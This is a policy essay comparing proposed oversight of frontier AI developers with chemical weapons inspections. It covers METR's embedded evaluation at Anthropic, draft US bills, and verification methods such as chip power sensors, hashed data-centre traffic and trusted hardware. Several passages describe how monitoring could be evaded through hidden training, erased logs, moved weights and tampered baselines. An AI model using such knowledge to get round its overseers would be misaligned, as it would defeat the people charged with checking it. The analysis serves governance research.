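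Redactions had mattered much less in the spring. METR said in its report on the four companies that, apart from exceptions it noted, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR's deeper access in the fall probably gave it better evidence and gave Anthropic more to redact.

Anthropic could redact evidence but could not veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have published the second conclusion.

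### Invited evaluators and compulsory inspectors

The table below compares METR's stay with a routine OPCW inspection of a chemical plant.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OPCW at a Schedule 2 plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors? | Anthropic | The OPCW, from a list that governments have screened |
| Who can refuse them? | Anthropic | The host government can reject individuals in advance; the company cannot |
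| Who pays them? | METR, without money from Anthropic | The OPCW's member governments |
| How long do they stay? | Eleven weeks | Up to 96 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Who decides what is confidential? | Anthropic | Mainly the host government |
| Who reads their findings? | The public, after redactions | The OPCW and the host government |

METR had far more time than a chemical inspector and could tell the public what it thought, but it had no legal power. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, although a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

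Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

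The findings METR published after Gyges wrote in September weakened the suggestion that METR would be too friendly to criticize its host, but they do not address the objection about authority. An AI company has most reason to end an evaluator's access when the evaluator is about to find something seriously damaging, whereas a chemical company in that position has to let the OPCW in.

Advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a similar complaint that month in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They wanted Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

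Compulsory inspections could also make redactions less damaging. METR writes for the public, so any evidence it publishes also reaches Anthropic's competitors. OPCW inspectors report to an organization that can read confidential information but must protect it. An AI regulator with similar duties could examine the evidence Anthropic redacted without publishing it.

### Objections to publishing data

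xAI has taken the trade-secret argument to court. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, arguing that the law would make it give away trade secrets. Monsanto used a similar argument in the 1984 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property.

Companies took different positions on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. In July 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the code's copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law.

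xAI's lawsuit is weak evidence of how it would respond to inspectors. California's law makes companies publish information that every competitor can read, whereas an inspector can examine the same information and keep it secret. American chemical companies made this distinction in the 1990s. They supported inspections and also asked Congress to exempt whatever the government learned from them from public requests for documents. An AI company could likewise oppose publication and accept inspection, although xAI's willingness to do so remains untested.

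### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a leaked confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is better evidence of which legal requirements the company would accept.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

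Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies' models. The companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. But the draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

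The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry." Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop.

Anthropic defended most of the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said lawmakers had asked what its published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic eventually wants in law, partly because ideas such as Amodei's were so new. Anthropic also promised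 to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, pointing out that people assume a company wants the bill it circulates, so a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiations. He is right that the text matters more than Anthropic's unstated wishes, since lawmakers can copy only the text they are given.

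Anthropic has also voluntarily accepted closer scrutiny from evaluators than its draft would require of the whole industry. METR, which evaluates Anthropic, is an established group that takes no payment and works inside the company. Under the draft, a company could comply by paying a self-certified evaluator.

That position may change. CMA, the American chemical manufacturers' association, opposed wider inspections in 1987 but was proposing them by 1991.

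### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three stricter proposals before it. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table below compares them with Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
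|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies could pay | By persuading a court of an imminent catastrophe | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organizations | By blocking dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Keeps them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | By withholding the approval every advanced model would need before release | Keeps them |
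| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | By an order from the Commerce Secretary | Keeps them |

Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill required independent audits and set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

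Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, AI companies already accept some government control over releases, even without a law defining when officials may refuse approval.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the chemical inspections. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the bill on 19 November. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models'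 capabilities grew and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Violations would carry civil penalties.

In one way the SAFE AI Act is more intrusive than the chemical treaty. The OPCW visits an average Schedule 2 plant about once every five and a half years, while the act's evaluators would be based inside the companies. The act also covers companies' internal use of their own models. A law that covered only releases would miss a model that a company kept for its own researchers.

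Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The chemical treaty delayed inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals even longer, until its fourth year. But AI changes faster than chemical manufacturing. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and the pace holds, the company's models will improve as much in those 18 months as they would have in about three years at the earlier pace.

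OpenAI's leaders have so far supported safety standards in general terms. In early December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future." This does not necessarily mean they want government evaluators in OpenAI's offices. CMA's endorsement of a chemical weapons ban in 1978 was similarly general.

All three bills would rely on an American regulator, putting AI companies in a position like that of American chemical companies inspected by the Environmental Protection Agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention also required chemical companies to admit inspectors from competing and sometimes hostile countries. None of the AI companies' existing arrangements with METR, Accenture or government testers requires them to admit such inspectors.

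### The antitrust lawsuit

The chemical industry worked out its position on inspections collectively, for example before the Canberra conference of 1989. AI companies doing the same would have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

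The lawsuit is a smaller threat to a joint position on inspections than it may seem. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. CMA and its foreign counterparts were asking governments for a treaty, and AI companies could jointly ask Congress for inspections on much the same legal basis.

A private agreement to slow down would be much riskier, and Amodei's proposal links embedded evaluators to slowing down. He called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments," meaning promises to limit the speed of AI development. If AI companies agreed among themselves to admit evaluators to check that everyone was slowing down, the subscribers' lawyers could argue that the evaluators were there to enforce an illegal agreement. That argument would be much weaker if Congress had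 ordered the inspections.

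## AI and chemical companies' incentives compared

Researchers who design international agreements on AI often borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and proposes an AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW, especially on how the OPCW deals with industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares the chips that train AI models to the precursors of chemical weapons, because both have mostly ordinary uses and may be more practical to control than what people make with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the American chemical weapons law of 1998 as a precedent for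 making private companies obey an AI treaty.

The OPCW wants AI companies to cooperate because AI tools could help people design toxic chemicals. But it cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its test results for review, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out.

Some writers doubt that the precedent applies. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that checking limits on AI development is fundamentally different from checking earlier agreements on dual-use technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues concede that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is. Thiodiglycol posed a milder version of this problem, and the chemical treaty dealt with it by counting tonnes and auditing records. Inspectors could measure computing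 power too, but it indicates danger less reliably than tonnes of a chemical do.

Much of the research on AI agreements focuses on whether inspectors could detect cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements and deliberately leaves out commercial objections. But the chemical industry helped with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and AI companies' reasons to help or resist differ from those of chemical companies.

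### What inspections would restrict

American chemical companies no longer made chemical weapons when they endorsed a ban, so the ban cost them no sales. A limit on training the most capable AI models would restrict the main business of OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals. In FAR.AI's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a supporter of a treaty to stop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) acknowledged that AI's market is much larger than those in earlier cases. The supporter argued that a superintelligence outside human control would kill its makers along with everyone else, so nobody would gain by building one. A company will act on that argument only if its leaders believe it applies to their own models. If they trust their own safety work, they may conclude that only their rivals need inspecting.

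Some rules would restrict the business less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of requiring companies to test whether a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Inspectors checking this rule would not interfere with most sales, just as chemical inspectors let a factory keep making thiodiglycol for ink.

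A company might even want inspections if governments had already stopped its training. Suppose governments halt all large training runs after an accident and let a company resume once inspectors can confirm that it follows agreed safety rules. The company expects its next model to earn $500 million a month and inspections to cost $1 billion, including the risk of leaks. Inspections would only have cost it money before the halt, but now they pay for themselves if they let it resume more than two months sooner than it otherwise could. German chemical exporters had a similar reason to welcome inspections after the Rabta scandal.

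But somebody would first have to impose the halt, and AI companies would have strong reasons to fight it. If they expected it to end soon anyway, they would have little reason to let inspectors in. Inspectors would also need something they could certify. They can check how much computing power went into a model, but AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If governments had stopped training because nobody knew how to make the models safe, inspections could not get training restarted. A company that had fallen behind might also prefer the halt to continue, because it would keep the leaders from getting further ahead.

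### Weights and methods

The engineer who spied on Monsanto's plant at Luling learned enough to save a competitor time and money, but the competitor would still have had to build a plant. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a finished product, and a thief needs only chips to run them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about four and a half hours.

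The size of the weights file also helps to protect it. No inspector can memorize two terabytes, so a company can protect its weights from visitors by barring them from connecting devices to its machines. Methods are harder to protect. A better way to train a model may fit in one sentence, such as which data to use first, and an inspector who overhears it can repeat it to a rival.

Some chemical secrets, such as the name of a catalyst, are just as short. Plants can keep the catalyst secret because inspectors can count tonnes of chemicals without knowing it. Likewise, an AI inspector who checks only how much computing power a company uses wouldn't need to know the company's methods. Limits on research would remove that protection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses checks that a company is using only algorithms that are already known or irrelevant to the most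 advanced AI. A person or program would then have to read the company's code. The paper suggests automated review to protect privacy, but the company would still have to trust whoever controlled the software.

AI companies may have less to lose from inspections than they think. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that their secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and internal chat, and that foreign governments can bribe employees or break into networks. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point about chemical plants in 1993, but their owners still insisted on protection from inspectors. An AI company could also reply that it should close existing leaks rather than give a rival government organized access.

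AI secrets probably lose their value faster than chemical ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas developing and testing a new pesticide used to take about ten years. A leaked training method may be worth little in two years, but those two years may be the only time the company can profit from it.

Inspectors leaving to work for a company's competitors are a bigger worry in AI than they were in chemistry. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who joined an AI company could therefore earn almost four times as much, or more, and would bring whatever they had learned about its competitors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons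 for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the nuclear agency's statement that there had been no substantiated leak of its confidential inspection data since 1970, but private companies did not compete nearly as hard to hire its inspectors.

The theft of a process for making plastic costs its owner sales, but the theft of weights would also be a security problem, because it could give a hostile government or a criminal group a powerful model without its safeguards. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate hearing that the company had stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China or other restricted regions. A company with that policy would find it very hard to accept a Chinese inspector.

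### Checking a data center without seeing the model

Several research groups are trying to give inspectors useful evidence that contains no secrets. The simplest idea is to measure the current an AI chip draws, which follows a different pattern when the chip is training a model than when it is answering users' questions. Inspectors could clamp a sensor around the chip's power cable, record the pattern while the chip does the work its owner has declared, and investigate if the pattern later changed.

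In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried this on one Nvidia chip. The detector had learned only from examples of permitted work, yet it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The sensor shows when a chip is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing, but it does not read weights or code. A rival could still use it to learn how much computing power a company devotes to training. The main weakness is that the detector becomes unreliable if the first recording, which inspectors make on the company's own chips, is incomplete or the company has tampered with it. False alarms would be another problem. A single false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at the rate it implies, 100,000 chips would set off about 270,000 false alarms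 a day.

A single meter for the whole building would produce far fewer alarms, though training is harder to detect that way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data center's electricity use and concludes that a meter outside the operator's control could detect training in which the chips work in step. Hiding such training would be expensive. Inspectors would not have to go near the chips, so companies might object less.

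Inspectors could also check the data that enters and leaves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables between a data center and the outside world. It turns the traffic into hashes, short strings of characters that change if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company has to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the work to check whether the company described it truthfully. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

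Rerunning the work requires the model, so the weights would have to enter the secure facility, which moves much of the risk from the data center to one closely guarded place. The design does not directly stop a company from training a forbidden model, though getting the results out unnoticed would be hard. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they leave the secure facility to others. Exact reruns are difficult because a model does not always produce the same output twice.

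Another approach relies on the chips to report what they do. Some chips can already keep data hidden from the machine's owner and produce a signed record of the software they ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that works this way and says the technique is becoming practical for running AI models. But Microsoft's customers want protection from a cloud company, whereas treaty inspectors would have to rely on chips held by a government that might be trying to cheat. MIRI warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-equipped state. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually give inspectors the most complete view of how a company uses its chips, but that governments might first have to replace the insecure ones.

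AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection," which would require no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and read their messages, code and work logs. The table compares this with the three technical methods.

| Method | What inspectors would receive | What could still leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current sensor | The pattern of each chip's electricity use | How much computing power goes into training | Tested on one chip |
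| Device on outside cables | Hashes of the traffic | Weights and customers' data, if someone broke into the secure facility | A design |
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the software that ran | Whatever a flaw in the chip exposed | On sale, but perhaps not secure against governments |
| Whole-lab inspection | Messages, code, logs and conversations with staff | Almost everything | Usable now |

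The only method ready for use between rival governments is thus the one companies have most reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that whistleblower programs and staff interviews needed little preparation, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

Better technology may not end the conflict. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that better AI tools also let inspectors infer more from the same evidence. An alarm from a current sensor, like a match on a blinded instrument at a chemical plant, does not show what caused it, so someone has to go and look.

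AI inspections could be narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which mentions the drug industry's campaign to protect its secrets, suggests inspecting only the largest groups of chips. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring, so they would not need to see the model.

### How often inspectors would come

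Chemical companies could accept broad inspections partly because each plant would receive so few. If an AI treaty used the same limit on visits, a country that declared 40 large data centers could receive five visits a year, so each data center would have a 12.5 percent chance of one.

The burden on each company would be larger than this suggests. If eight companies owned five of the data centers each, and the five visits went to different sites, each company would have a 51 percent chance of at least one visit a year. An AI company may also run the same model at all its sites, so a visit to any of them could bring inspectors close to its most valuable secret. A chemical company can use a different process in each plant.

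Five visits would also catch very few cheats. A company that secretly trained a model for three months at one of the 40 sites would have only about a 3 percent chance of being visited during that time. An inspector who came later might not find the kind of traces left in a chemical plant, because the company could have moved the weights elsewhere and erased the logs, and the chips would look the same as before.

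AI proposals would therefore require far more monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system they consider technically sufficient, in which inspectors would at first have ongoing access to the chips, supplemented by cameras, electricity and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include on-site inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. At that rate, 40 data centers would have about 90 a year instead of five.

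Unlike a maker of unlisted chemicals, an AI company could not expect decades between inspections. But constant monitoring may still be tolerable. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. The head of Hercules later signed the chemical manufacturers' letter in favor of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the experience had evidently not turned the company against inspections. However, the Americans at Votkinsk mainly watched the trucks leaving the factory, which is closer to putting a device on a data center's outside cables than to having an inspector read engineers' messages.

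### Public opinion

Chemical companies supported a chemical weapons ban partly to repair their reputation, and AI companies now face widespread public unease. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of early October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities of every party, age group and gender said it was too fast, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026).

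A company could decide to accept inspections because of numbers like these. If a large majority in both parties wants slower development, Congress could pass something harsher than inspections, and a company that had already accepted them would be in a better position to argue against it. CMA made a similar calculation when it chose to help write the chemical treaty.

The poll does not show that inspections would satisfy the public, however. People worry about jobs, electricity use, inequality and cyberattacks, among other things, and confirming that a company has tested its model properly would not help someone who has lost a job to it. Chemical companies could distance themselves from weapons by turning down a small Army contract, but AI companies have no similar way to distance themselves from AI. Most people in the poll seem to want slower development, which would cost the companies much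 more than inspections. Dow's long defense of the herbicide 2,4,5-T suggests that a company will resist its critics when they object to a product it still wants to sell.

Employees may have more influence than the general public. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a research group in Washington. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Student protests made recruiting awkward for Dow in the 1960s, but the AI employees already worked for the companies, and rivals would gladly hire many of them. However, their request was easy to endorse because it asked for tools that would put little burden on the companies until a government used them.

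### Trade and fair burdens

Countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention lose some of their trade with its members. CMA's highest estimate of the trade at risk in 1997 equaled about 1 percent of the industry's exports. An AI treaty could threaten outsiders with a much greater loss, because so few companies can make advanced chips, and a country that could not buy them might be unable to train leading models. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. They describe a system whose members would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside it.

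This would put heavy pressure on a small country with an ambitious AI company. China would be harder to pressure, because the United States already restricts its access to chips and cannot threaten a penalty it has already imposed. The United States could instead offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some broad bans and bring American companies more revenue. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes first developing such checks, including video inspections of data centers, for export controls and later using them to monitor an international agreement.

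That bargain would divide the American AI industry. Chemical companies hoped to gain from freer trade because they were the exporters. Chipmakers would likewise gain sales, but the companies that train models would face better-equipped Chinese rivals. Chhabra told the Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic would therefore see a looser chip trade as a drawback of the treaty.

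Germany's trade restrictions helped push the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but other countries could not easily use chips to push it into an AI treaty. Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American military support, so they are unlikely to cut off American AI companies. Restricting access to customers is a more plausible form of pressure. The European Union, for example, could require inspections of any company that sells powerful models there, even if the company's own government had not joined the treaty. The company would then have to weigh its European sales against its secrets, much as American chemical manufacturers weighed their export markets.

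Chemical manufacturers also wanted inspections to cover their foreign competitors. American AI companies have the same reason to insist on inspections in China, but inspectors would first have to find the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and some of the rest had no known owner. Before opening its own data centers to inspectors, an American company could fairly ask who was checking those chips.

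Countries might also join for the benefits of membership. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the OPCW supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry, and they suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications of AI. This would appeal to governments of countries without a leading AI company. The AI companies would want to know who would pay for what they shared.

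### A few rivals

CMA represented about 180 companies and spent years working out a common position with foreign associations. The leading AI developers are a handful of direct competitors, and they have already disagreed about Europe's code of practice. But a few companies can settle their differences faster than 180 can. A treaty that covered only the largest data centers would also spare small firms the burden that worried Dixie Chemical.

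The harder problem is that each AI company may hope to dominate the industry. No chemical company could expect to do that by keeping inspectors out of its plants, but some people expect the first developer of much more capable AI to gain a lasting advantage. Daley argues that a country with such a lead would have no incentive to accept monitoring, while the countries behind it might welcome monitoring, and the same reasoning applies to companies.

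Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. An AI company that expects to be first this year and third the next has some reason to want rules that bind whoever is ahead. Each company may also want someone to check whether its rivals are cutting corners, because it cannot check them itself. Western chemical companies had a similar motive when they asked for broader inspections in 1991.

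Rivalry between AI companies could still hinder the practical work of developing inspections. CMA sent experts to Geneva for years and helped arrange a trial inspection at the Akzo plant. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and attempts to defeat the proposed monitoring systems, but a company that ran such a trial alone would bear the cost and the risk of leaks while its competitors learned from the results.

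### Governments' own secrets

The US government rejected the chemical industry's broad proposal partly because it would have opened secret military sites to foreign inspectors. AI inspections could cause the same conflict on a larger scale, since armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same kinds of chips as AI companies and sometimes the same models. The draft superintelligence treaty acknowledges that governments might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities. A government could then stop an AI company from admitting inspectors even if the company was willing, and a company that opposed inspections could let its government refuse them.

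AI's military value is also a reason to doubt that governments would accept the limits. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from a research group at Oxford, finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. When the United States gave up chemical weapons, it still had nuclear weapons and the world's strongest conventional forces. A government that expects AI to decide future wars may see no substitute for it.

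Supporters of inspections point to nuclear arms control. AI Frontiers notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But both countries kept enough weapons to deter an attack, and Daley doubts that an AI race would provide the same reason for restraint if one side hoped for a lasting monopoly. Daley also notes that in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

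Exempting military data centers from an AI treaty would protect governments' secrets, but a government could then do forbidden training there. Managed access would help less than it does in a chemical plant, because the model a government wants to keep secret might be the one the treaty forbids. In a chemical plant, an inspector can test the floor for traces of nerve agent while a secret machine unrelated to the treaty stays covered.

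Governments may also be reluctant to accuse one another, as suggested by the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which have never been used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by having unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. This would make it harder to ignore a violation by a country with powerful allies, but a false alarm could send foreign inspectors to a military data center, a risk that the United States refused to take with its chemical sites.
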